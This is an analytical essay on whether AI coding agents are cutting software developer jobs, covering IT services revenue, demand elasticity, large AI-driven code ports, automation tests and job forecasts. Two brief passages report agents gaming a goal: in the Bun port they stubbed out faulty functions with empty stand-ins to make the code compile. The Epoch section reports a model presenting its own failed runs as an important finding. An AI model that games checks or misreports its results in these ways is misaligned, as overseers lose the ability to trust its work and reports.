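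### Revenue growing faster than staff

Revenue is growing slightly faster than headcount at the three companies with comparable figures. Over the year to September 2026, revenue per employee rose by about 2 percent at TCS, 1.3 percent at Infosys and 1 percent at HCLTech. Cognizant, an American company with a similar business, reported a 5 percent rise for 2025. Vijayakumar said in late 2025 that HCLTech's revenue had grown by 4 to 5 percent over the previous couple of years with no growth in headcount.

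Small changes in timing can distort such a comparison. HCLTech's headcount would have been 1.2 percent lower than a year earlier without the people it added between July and September 2026, most of them graduates who had barely started work. Its revenue per employee would have risen by almost 4 percent instead of 1 percent.

Higher prices can also raise revenue without any change in how people work. Sanghrajka said most of Infosys's growth in the year to March 2026 came from pricing, because the volume of work was weaker. AI projects, for which clients pay more, accounted for part of this, according to Sanghrajka. But a company that charges more for an AI project has not necessarily used AI to replace anyone.

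Subcontractors have a similar effect, since they bring in revenue without adding to headcount. Krithivasan said that many of TCS's AI projects last only one or two quarters, unlike traditional maintenance work, so hiring permanent staff for them may not make sense. Kashish's most striking example is the mid-sized company Coforge, whose revenue grew by about 30 percent in a year while its employee costs grew by about 20 percent. But employee costs depend on pay as well as headcount, so hiring lower-paid staff would produce the same gap.

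AI can also displace workers without raising revenue per employee. In the contract example, the company needs 40 fewer engineers after agents save 20 percent of the labour, but each remaining engineer still brings in $50,000 because the client receives the whole saving. If the agents save only 10 percent, revenue per engineer falls. Revenue per employee therefore depends on both how much work AI does and how the client and supplier divide the savings.

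Gaurav Vasu, who runs UnearthInsight, thinks the old link between staff and revenue largely still holds, with both growing by a few percent a year. Growth is also slow outside India. Accenture, which Business Standard calls the industry leader, forecast in October that its weak growth would continue. When revenue and hiring are both weak across the industry, company totals are not enough to separate the effect of AI from that of cautious clients.

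Researchers could do this better with contract records. Many renewal dates, like the Copilot contract reviews that Raymond and Dillon used, were fixed before coding agents existed, so researchers could compare staffing on contracts that have recently come up for renewal with staffing on similar contracts that have not. They could also follow what happened to the people who came off the renewed contracts. The companies have not published such records. When an analyst asked in July how much of TCS's business had already been through this repricing, Krithivasan said it was difficult to quantify.

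## Whether cheaper software creates enough new work

A client that gets a discount on one software project can afford to start another. The total number of developers could therefore grow even if coding agents reduce the number needed per project. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, argues that this is why developers' jobs in the United States have survived three years of AI. Bessen is right that the number of jobs has grown, but it is much less clear that cheaper software is the reason, because nobody seems to have measured how strongly demand for software responds to its price.

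### How productivity affects jobs

The starting point is an identity:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

Suppose 100 developers each finish 10 features a year, or 1,000 in total. If an agent lets each of them finish 11, about 91 developers can produce the same 1,000, and all 100 keep their jobs only if customers want 1,100.

For small changes, the growth of a ratio is roughly the growth of the top minus the growth of the bottom:

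employment growth = output growth − productivity growth

Output can grow because customers want more software for reasons unrelated to its price, such as a new regulation or a growing economy. It can also grow because software gets cheaper. The price falls by the productivity gain times the pass-through, which here means the share of the gain that reaches buyers. Multiplying this fall by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in purchases for each 1 percent fall in price, gives the extra output:

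output growth = demand growth from other causes + pass-through × price elasticity × productivity growth

Putting this into the previous equation gives

employment growth = demand growth from other causes + (pass-through × price elasticity − 1) × productivity growth

The −1 is the labour that higher productivity saves, and the term before it is the work that lower prices bring back. The table shows the effect of a 10 percent rise in productivity when demand does not grow for any other reason.

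| Pass-through | Price elasticity | Calculation | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | (1 × 0.5 − 1) × 10% | About −5% |
| Full | 1.5 | (1 × 1.5 − 1) × 10% | About +5% |
| Half | 1.5 | (0.5 × 1.5 − 1) × 10% | About −2.5% |

The last two rows assume the same price elasticity of demand for software, but jobs are lost in the last one because sellers keep half the productivity gain. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the usual rule that higher productivity adds jobs when the elasticity is above 1. That rule assumes sellers pass the full gain on to buyers as lower prices. If they pass on only half, the elasticity has to be above 2 to add jobs.

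Even if sellers pass on all their savings, the price of software falls by less than productivity rises, because the price also covers servers, marketing and office rent. If developers' pay makes up 60 percent of the price, a 10 percent productivity gain can lower the price by only about 6 percent. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, sales would rise by about 9 percent and employment would fall by about 1 percent.

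Pass-through probably also depends on who the software is for. A bank that builds its own software gets the saving directly, while a bank that hires a contractor has to negotiate for it. A publisher of packaged software may not lower its price at all. Productivity in the formula means finished software per worker, and Chen and Stratton found that only part of the gain in coding leads to more finished software.

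### Bessen's figures

Bessen counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Bessen measures productivity as the country's software output per developer, adjusted for price changes. It grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Bessen says that output has grown much faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, but does not say over which years.

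The 9.3 percent figure almost certainly covers the whole period since 2003. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*, which tracks how much software American businesses buy or build, growth also averaged 9.3 percent from 2003 to 2025, but it has averaged only 8.3 percent since 2022. Subtracting 6.0 from 9.3 would therefore mix two periods and make recent job growth look too fast.

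| Growth, % a year | 2003–2022 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software output (Bureau of Economic Analysis) | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Output per developer (Bessen) | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Developers (the difference) | 5.6 | 2.3 |

On these figures, the number of developers is still growing, but less than half as fast as before. The slowdown of 3.3 percentage points a year is close to what Crane and Soto estimated for coders using a different method. About two thirds of the slowdown comes from faster productivity growth and the rest from slower output growth.

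Growth of 2.3 percent a year would have added only about 150,000 developers in three years, so the increase of over 400,000 looks too large, perhaps partly because it depends on the count for a single month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* gives an average of about 2.25 million employed developers for 2025.

Bessen reasons that if demand grows faster than productivity, the number of developers must increase. This is true by definition, because Bessen calculated productivity by dividing output by the number of developers. Any rise in that number will therefore appear as output growing faster than productivity, whether customers bought more software because it was cheaper or for some other reason.

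Each row of the next table fits output growth of 8.3 percent, productivity growth of 6.0 percent and job growth of 2.3 percent.

| Pass-through × elasticity | Demand growth due to lower prices, % a year | Demand growth from other causes, % a year | Net effect of productivity growth on jobs, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.3 | −6.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 1.38 | 8.3 | 0 | +2.3 |

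Bessen's account requires something like the last two rows, but the data fit the first two equally well. In the first two, rising productivity is eliminating developer jobs, but the loss is hidden because demand is growing for other reasons.

AI can explain only part of the productivity growth, since developers were becoming more productive long before ChatGPT. If AI caused the entire 2.1-point acceleration in that growth, it slowed annual job growth by 2.1 points in the first row and about 1 point in the second, and raised it by 0.8 points in the last.

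### Demand that might have grown anyway

Demand for software was growing fast before AI could have made software much cheaper. Real software investment grew by about 15 percent in both 2021 and 2022, then by about 7 percent in each of the next two years. Growth rose to 11 percent in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 investment was 13.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The recent acceleration came as coding agents spread, so it is compatible with Bessen's argument.

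But software investment can also grow because businesses buy AI products, which are themselves software. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond, 2026) suggests that businesses' growing use of AI may partly explain the rapid growth in software investment from 2021 to 2024. If a retailer buys an AI system to answer customers' questions, software output rises even if no other program has become cheaper. Developers are employed to build such systems, so AI may be creating jobs in this way, but this demand doesn't come from lower prices and isn't evidence of how customers respond to them.

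The investment figures also include software that American businesses buy from abroad. When a US insurer pays an Indian company for a claims system, American software investment rises, but the developers are in India. Dividing total investment by the number of American developers therefore overstates their productivity.

Real investment in custom software, the kind that IT services companies write for clients, grew by about 15 percent a year from 2020 to 2022 but by only 5 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. Investment in software that businesses build for themselves kept growing at about 8 percent a year, the bureau found. If contractors' productivity rose by 6 percent a year, the same rate as for developers in general, investment growth of 5 percent would have been too slow to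 maintain their jobs.

Software publishers show how quickly the balance can change. The output figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real Sectoral Output for Information*, and the productivity figures come from its *Output per Worker for Information*. The Bureau updated the two series about three months apart, so the implied changes in employment are approximate.

| Year | Output | Output per worker | Implied employment |
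|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +11.8% | +1.2% | +10% |
| 2022 | +15.3% | +0.6% | +15% |
| 2023 | +11.4% | +2.4% | +9% |
| 2024 | +3.8% | +5.3% | −1% |

In 2024 productivity grew faster than output, so the industry needed slightly fewer people. The modest rise in productivity growth would not have reduced employment if output had kept growing by more than 10 percent. Output growth recovered to 12.1 percent in 2025.

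AI can also reduce demand for what a software company sells. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this has happened to some companies, such as the homework-help service Chegg. Developers at such companies can lose their jobs even if no AI tool can do their work.

### The trouble with software prices

Bessen's explanation requires software to have become cheaper. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, software prices fell 1.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 but only 0.4 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. This slowdown came just as productivity growth, by Bessen's measure, increased.

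Buyers care about the price of software relative to other things, and most other prices rose. If general inflation was about 2 percent a year in the first period and 3 percent in the second, the relative price of software fell by about 4 percent a year in the first and 3.5 percent in the second. This may well have supported demand in both periods, but there is no sign that the relative price fell faster after ChatGPT.

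However, the official index may miss much of the fall in software prices, because it is hard to track the price of a program that a company commissions once, or builds for itself and never sells. Fleming (2024) reports that Byrne and Corrado found that prices fell much faster than the official index shows.

| Period | Official index, % a year | Byrne and Corrado, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2004 | −2.1 | −5.5 |
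| 2004–2008 | −0.7 | −3.5 |
| 2008–2014 | −1.9 | −4.1 |

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by the price index, so an error in the index also affects output and productivity. If prices have fallen 3 points a year faster than the index since 2022, output grew by about 11.3 percent a year and productivity by about 9.0 percent, while job growth would still be 2.3 percent. If the index has always been wrong by the same amount, productivity growth still accelerated by 2.1 points. But if AI has made software cheaper in ways that the index misses, both the acceleration and the fall in prices are larger than measured.

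Short-term price data are too erratic to settle this. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series, software prices fell at a 12.0 percent annual rate in the second quarter of 2025 and rose at a 7.1 percent annual rate in the third.

### Estimates of the elasticity

No one appears to have directly estimated the price elasticity of demand for software as a whole from what buyers paid and how much they bought. This would be hard to do, because changes in demand also affect prices and purchases. A researcher would need a price cut that wasn't caused by a change in demand, and a reliable measure of the quantity of software.

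The nearest substitute is an AI model's estimate. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report published by OpenAI, Richmond (2026) asked a GPT-5.4 model how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy over two or three years if its price fell by 10 percent. The model rated software developers and graphic designers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and firefighters and home health aides among those with the least elastic.

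Richmond calls these figures "GPT-generated proxies" and does not present them as a replacement for causal evidence. A language model may be repeating the common belief that demand for software is endless. Richmond's comparison with teachers is also less reassuring than the report suggests. The model's elasticities for teachers range from 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers found 0.72. Errors of that size would matter for developers. If all the savings from AI are passed on to customers as lower prices, developer jobs increase when the elasticity is above 1 and decrease when it is below 1. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work for the people who use it.

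Unemployment figures do not yet support the framework's sorting of jobs either. Richmond found that between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points both in jobs the framework classifies as likely to grow with AI and in those it classifies as at high risk of automation.

IT services contracts might provide better evidence. A price cut raises total spending if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. For example, if the price of a client's contract fell from $10 million to $8 million, the saving would have to lead the client to order more than $2 million of additional work. TCS has not published how much work its clients order after such a saving, or how much they would have ordered anyway.

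### What happened in textiles

Even a good estimate of how demand responds to lower prices, based on past data, might not apply for long. *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019) used two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. In each industry, automation at first came with rapid job growth because demand was highly elastic. Later, once customers had most of what they wanted, further automation reduced employment.

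Cloth is the clearest case. During the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make it, and its price fell sharply. People bought so much more that textile employment grew for over a century. By the mid-20th century, as Bessen puts it, "closets were full", and cheaper cloth brought few new sales.

The same could happen with software. Suppose a company has a list of possible projects, some worth far more to it than others. Suppose also that at first each project takes one developer a year to complete, and only ten are worth the cost.

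| Labour per project | Projects worth doing | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 25 | 12.5 |
| 3 months | 30 | 7.5 |

The first halving of the cost makes many useful projects affordable and creates work. The second adds only a few projects, which the company had little need for, so it needs fewer developers than it had at the start. The developers could not have predicted this drop from the effect of the first halving.

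History gives some reason to hope that the first stage can last a long time. According to Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, the three industries gained jobs for more decades than they lost them. Unlike with cloth, developers keep inventing new uses for software. Bessen expects this to continue for the near future, with people still needed to design products and check that they work. Software investment has accelerated recently, which does not suggest that customers have all the software they want.

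Bessen also points out that output per developer rose by about 150 percent between 2003 and 2025 while the number of developers grew, and finds it hard to see why "a mere 50 percent improvement" from AI would be different. One reason is speed. At 3.9 percent a year, a 50 percent improvement takes almost 11 years, during which demand also grows for other reasons. With AI it might take three years, which means productivity growth of about 14.5 percent a year. Suppose pass-through is full, the elasticity is 0.5 and demand grows by 5 percent a year from other causes:

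- Over 11 years: 5% + (0.5 − 1) × 3.9% ≈ +3% a year
- Over three years: 5% + (0.5 − 1) × 14.5% ≈ −2% a year

An improvement that adds jobs when it comes slowly removes them when it comes fast. Buyers may also receive a smaller share of the gain through lower prices when productivity rises quickly, because clients on fixed-price contracts may get no discount until renewal. If buyers received only half the gain during those three years, employment would fall by about 6 percent a year.

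## How predictions of future job losses are argued and tested

The number of developers is still rising, but many people expect it to fall as agents improve. Their argument rests on four premises, which they seldom spell out:

- Agents will do most software development tasks.
- Firms will reorganise their work around agents.
- Demand for software will not grow enough to make up for the labour saved.
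- People will keep no essential role in making software.

Large losses would not require all four premises to hold. If agents did 60 percent of the work and demand stayed flat, companies would need only 40 percent of their developers, even if those who remained were indispensable. The premise about people's role affects how far the losses could go, because a large enough rise in demand can bring the jobs back only while some part of the work needs a person. After that, companies can produce any amount of extra software without hiring a developer.

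The prediction still requires the premises about tasks, firms and demand to all be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of large losses would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The combined chance would be somewhat higher because the premises are not independent: firms are more likely to reorganise around agents that work well.

### Whether agents can do most development tasks

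Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator used coding agents to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in the old language should look in the new one. Agents then translated 1,448 files. For each change, one agent wrote the code and two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. The code did not compile at first. About 64 agents at a time fixed some 16,000 compilation errors, then worked through the failing tests until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

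The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and the new version also fixes 128 older ones. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has an interest in how the port is seen, but Claude Code has run on the new version since June.

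A port suits agents unusually well, though. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the test suite made more than a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and an agent could quickly find out whether its work had succeeded. A developer who builds a claims system for an insurer has no such reference and must first find out what the insurer wants. Even on Bun, the agents took shortcuts when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, replacing some faulty functions with empty stand-ins until he changed the instructions.

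GitHub's port of the software behind its Copilot agent may be a better guide to what other companies could do. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that the port produced 800,000 lines of Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. But the work took about 14.5 weeks, nine times as long as Bun's port, according to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026). GitHub ported the code in stages, kept releasing new versions throughout and had people review the code. The 128 pull requests averaged over 6,000 lines each, so the reviewers probably relied heavily on automated tests.

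The best evidence on the other side comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece.

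One model had to plan and run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A new employee might also set the limit too low, but a good one would probably notice the mistake before writing up the result.

In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard on any task. But the best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent. If the two tests are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about a month.

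Epoch's results are also better evidence about research and design than about programming. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding, than on open-ended ones. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a harder benchmark in *GDPx* that covers eleven fields, including software engineering. The best model scored only 12 percent, but they designed the benchmark to challenge the strongest models, so agents could score low on it and still do most of the routine work in an ordinary software team.

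Agents can therefore already do some very large tasks if the goal is exact and a machine can check the result. It is much less clear whether they can do most of what developers are paid for, because nobody has good figures on how much of that work meets both conditions.

### Whether firms will reorganise around agents

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models reach the required standard.

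If these predictions are right, job losses could come suddenly. When a model's work is 65 or even 95 percent right, someone still has to find and correct the mistakes. Once the work is reliably good enough, that person may have nothing left to do. So small effects on employment today are weak evidence that the effects will stay small.

The main objection is that companies use much less AI than they could. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a paper published by Anthropic, compares what language models could do with what people use Claude for at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, models could greatly speed up 94 percent of the work, but Claude covers only 33 percent. Legal limits and the need for particular software or human checking can slow adoption. The gap is partly due to measuring only Claude, since developers also use other companies' models, but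 it is too large to dismiss.

Companies also depend on people who know how their systems work. This makes sudden layoffs difficult, but a firm can still shrink its teams by keeping those people and not replacing others who leave, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Some managers have cut jobs in anticipation of AI, which shows that they are willing to reorganise, but not that the new arrangement will work.

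### Whether demand will make up for the labour saved

No one has measured how strongly demand for software responds to its price, so this premise is the hardest to test. The two ports offer some evidence against it. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old version's faults indefinitely. Toub says a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The agents did not take this work from anyone, because no one would have paid people to do it.

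Before agents, companies seldom attempted such projects. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how about ten engineers at the software company Sentry spent a year and a half converting 95,000 lines of code, at an estimated cost of $2 million to $4 million. That is $21 to $42 a line, compared with about 31 cents a line for the AI that translated Bun. The jobs differed, and the Bun figure leaves out Sumner's pay, but such a large fall in cost must make many abandoned projects worth doing.

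However, new projects create few jobs if each one needs hardly any labour. Porting Bun by hand would take three engineers a year, or about 750 working days, and Sumner spent 11. A company would have to commission about 68 ports like his to employ as much labour as one port by hand. The labour needed for most software work has fallen far less. On Chen and Stratton's latest estimate, demand would have to grow by only about 14 percent to keep everyone employed.

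When demand grows could matter as much as how much it grows. Crane and Soto think cheaper coding is more likely to increase employment in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. Developers could therefore lose jobs for several years even if demand later grew enough to replace those jobs.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against the premise that people will keep no essential role. They compare software development to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to make, the middle is executing the decision, and the bottom is delivering the result. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that better models alone will not be enough to automate the other two.

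Suppose a bank wants an app that lets customers split a bill. Someone has to decide whether the app should work with other banks and what happens if one person refuses to pay. Someone then has to write the code, which is the execution step. Before customers can use the app, someone also has to make sure it works with the bank's older systems, satisfy the regulator and accept responsibility for any money that goes missing.

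Bun's port fits this division quite well. Sumner decided to attempt the port, translate everything at once and change as little of the program's behaviour as possible. Agents wrote the code. Sumner then confirmed that the tests had run, tried the program and chose when to merge the code. But agents also did much of the checking, which belongs at least partly to delivery.

Better agents would probably take over more of both outer layers. People do some of this work only because today's models do it badly, as in Epoch's failed experiment. A model with better judgement and access to a company's records and meetings could propose sensible features and test them on a few customers before a wider release. If companies let agents approve most changes and serious failures did not increase, human code review would no longer be a bottleneck, which would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case.

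Other parts of the work stay with people because a company needs someone with the authority to decide and responsibility for the result. Even with a more capable agent, the bank's customers and regulator would still want a person or a company to hold responsible. Changing this would take new laws and habits as well as better technology.

But responsibility may not require many people. One manager, who need not be a developer, could approve the work of agents that had replaced a team of ten. Even if developers keep all the deciding and delivering, the number of jobs depends on how much of their time goes into execution. The table assumes that agents take over all the execution and that the other layers need as much time as before.

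| Share of developers' time spent on execution | Developers needed for the same output | Growth in output needed to keep every job |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 233% |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that developers will disappear, but much less reason to expect as many of them as there are now. They are cautiously optimistic about overall demand, but say individual engineers' careers might be difficult even if demand stays strong.

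### Why exposure scores are not evidence of job losses

Predictions often rely on exposure scores, and a high score can make an occupation sound as if it will soon disappear. Some scores measure what AI could do, and others measure what people already use it for. Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure" combines the two by including a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. A task that Claude does by itself gets full weight, and one that a person does with Claude's help gets half.

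The figures below are for an invented developer.

| Task | Share of time | Counts towards what AI could do | Counts towards observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, mostly automated | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Fixing faults with Claude's help | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Writing documentation, little use of Claude | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Meeting clients | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Score** | | **80%** | **55%** |

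Both scores describe tasks, so neither shows what happens to the developer's job. An employer whose developers get faster might want fewer developers or more.

Crane and Soto compared two scores of exposure to AI, a widely used one based on what AI could do and one based on what people used Claude for, and found that they differ on about half of the most exposed employment. Both scores place coders near the top, so the difference matters less for software than for other office work. It matters a great deal for studies that compare "exposed" with "unexposed" workers across the whole economy, because the choice of score can change who is in each group.

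A usage score also depends on which company's users it covers. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of the Claude conversations in the data that Crane and Soto used, although only 3.4 percent of workers have such jobs. Another study they cite found that 4.2 percent of ChatGPT prompts on consumer plans concerned programming. ChatGPT's greater use outside work may explain part of that difference, but a score built on ChatGPT's data could still differ noticeably from one built on Claude's.

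Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent. To see whether exposure had led to job losses, Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment rates among the quarter of American workers with the highest exposure scores and the 30 percent who scored zero. The gap had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. People aged 22 to 25 were starting new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers found no such fall among older workers.

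The unemployment result rules out a disaster for office workers but not a serious problem for coders. The method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. Coders are 3.7 percent of workers, so if one in twenty of them lost a job and stayed unemployed, the rate in the most exposed quarter would rise by

0.05 × 3.7 / 25 ≈ 0.7 points

which the method would probably miss.

Earlier scores of this kind have a poor record. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that a prominent attempt to measure which jobs could move abroad identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but ten years later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate. The score may have correctly identified work that companies could move without helping to predict whether they would move it.

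### Dated forecasts

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a much shorter timetable for AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and people with strong records in forecasting tournaments for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

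| Forecast | What it predicts | By when | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 at the latest | Entry-level office employment still far above half its 2025 level |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that could replace the best human AI researchers is likely; a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work | End of 2027 | No AI that can replace the best researchers by then, without a deliberate slowdown |
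| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes this century | Such AI arriving in the next few years |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 10% more software developers | 2025 to 2035 | Several years of falling developer employment |

For Amodei's forecast to come true, job losses would have to speed up a great deal. In the Stanford payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent in the three and a half years to June 2026. Massenkoff and McCrory calculate that if the most exposed tenth of all workers lost their jobs, American unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent. Reaching even 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range, would therefore require job losses equal to about two thirds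 of that group. It is too early to judge the forecast because its deadline is more than three years away. It is also hard to refute because Amodei said that AI "could" do this.

The AI Futures Project forecasts what AI will be able to do, and AI could reach the project's milestones without anyone losing a job. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an AI model reaches the "Automated Coder" milestone when the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose that company finishes 100 features a year with both engineers and AI, 60 with AI alone and 50 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so the model meets the definition. But it would finish 40 fewer features a year without the engineers, so it has good reason to keep them. The milestone for AI researchers has a similar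 definition and the same limitation. AI that could do all white-collar work would threaten jobs much more directly.

The new forecast depends heavily on one estimate. METR judged that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. This mismatch was a good reason to change the forecast, but also to avoid putting too much trust in the models behind it.

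The group first overestimated the pace of AI progress, then underestimated it. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a figure later revised to 75 percent. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

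The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to outperform professionals across nearly all desk work about two decades later than the AI Futures Project does. Their definitions of this milestone are too similar to explain much of the gap. The survey's timing explains a little more, because the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's models and METR's estimate came out. The panel's later dates are no assurance for developers, because its milestone requires AI to master every non-physical occupation, and AI could master programming many years before the last of them.

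The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection is the only one of the four that gives a number of developers. It implies growth of about 1 percent a year, almost exactly the recent rate that Crane and Soto found for coders. This match is expected if the Bureau mostly extends past trends. Massenkoff and McCrory note that its occupational forecasts have usually had the direction right, but have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends in a straight line. That method cannot predict a sudden change, so the projection is weak evidence that agents won't cause one.
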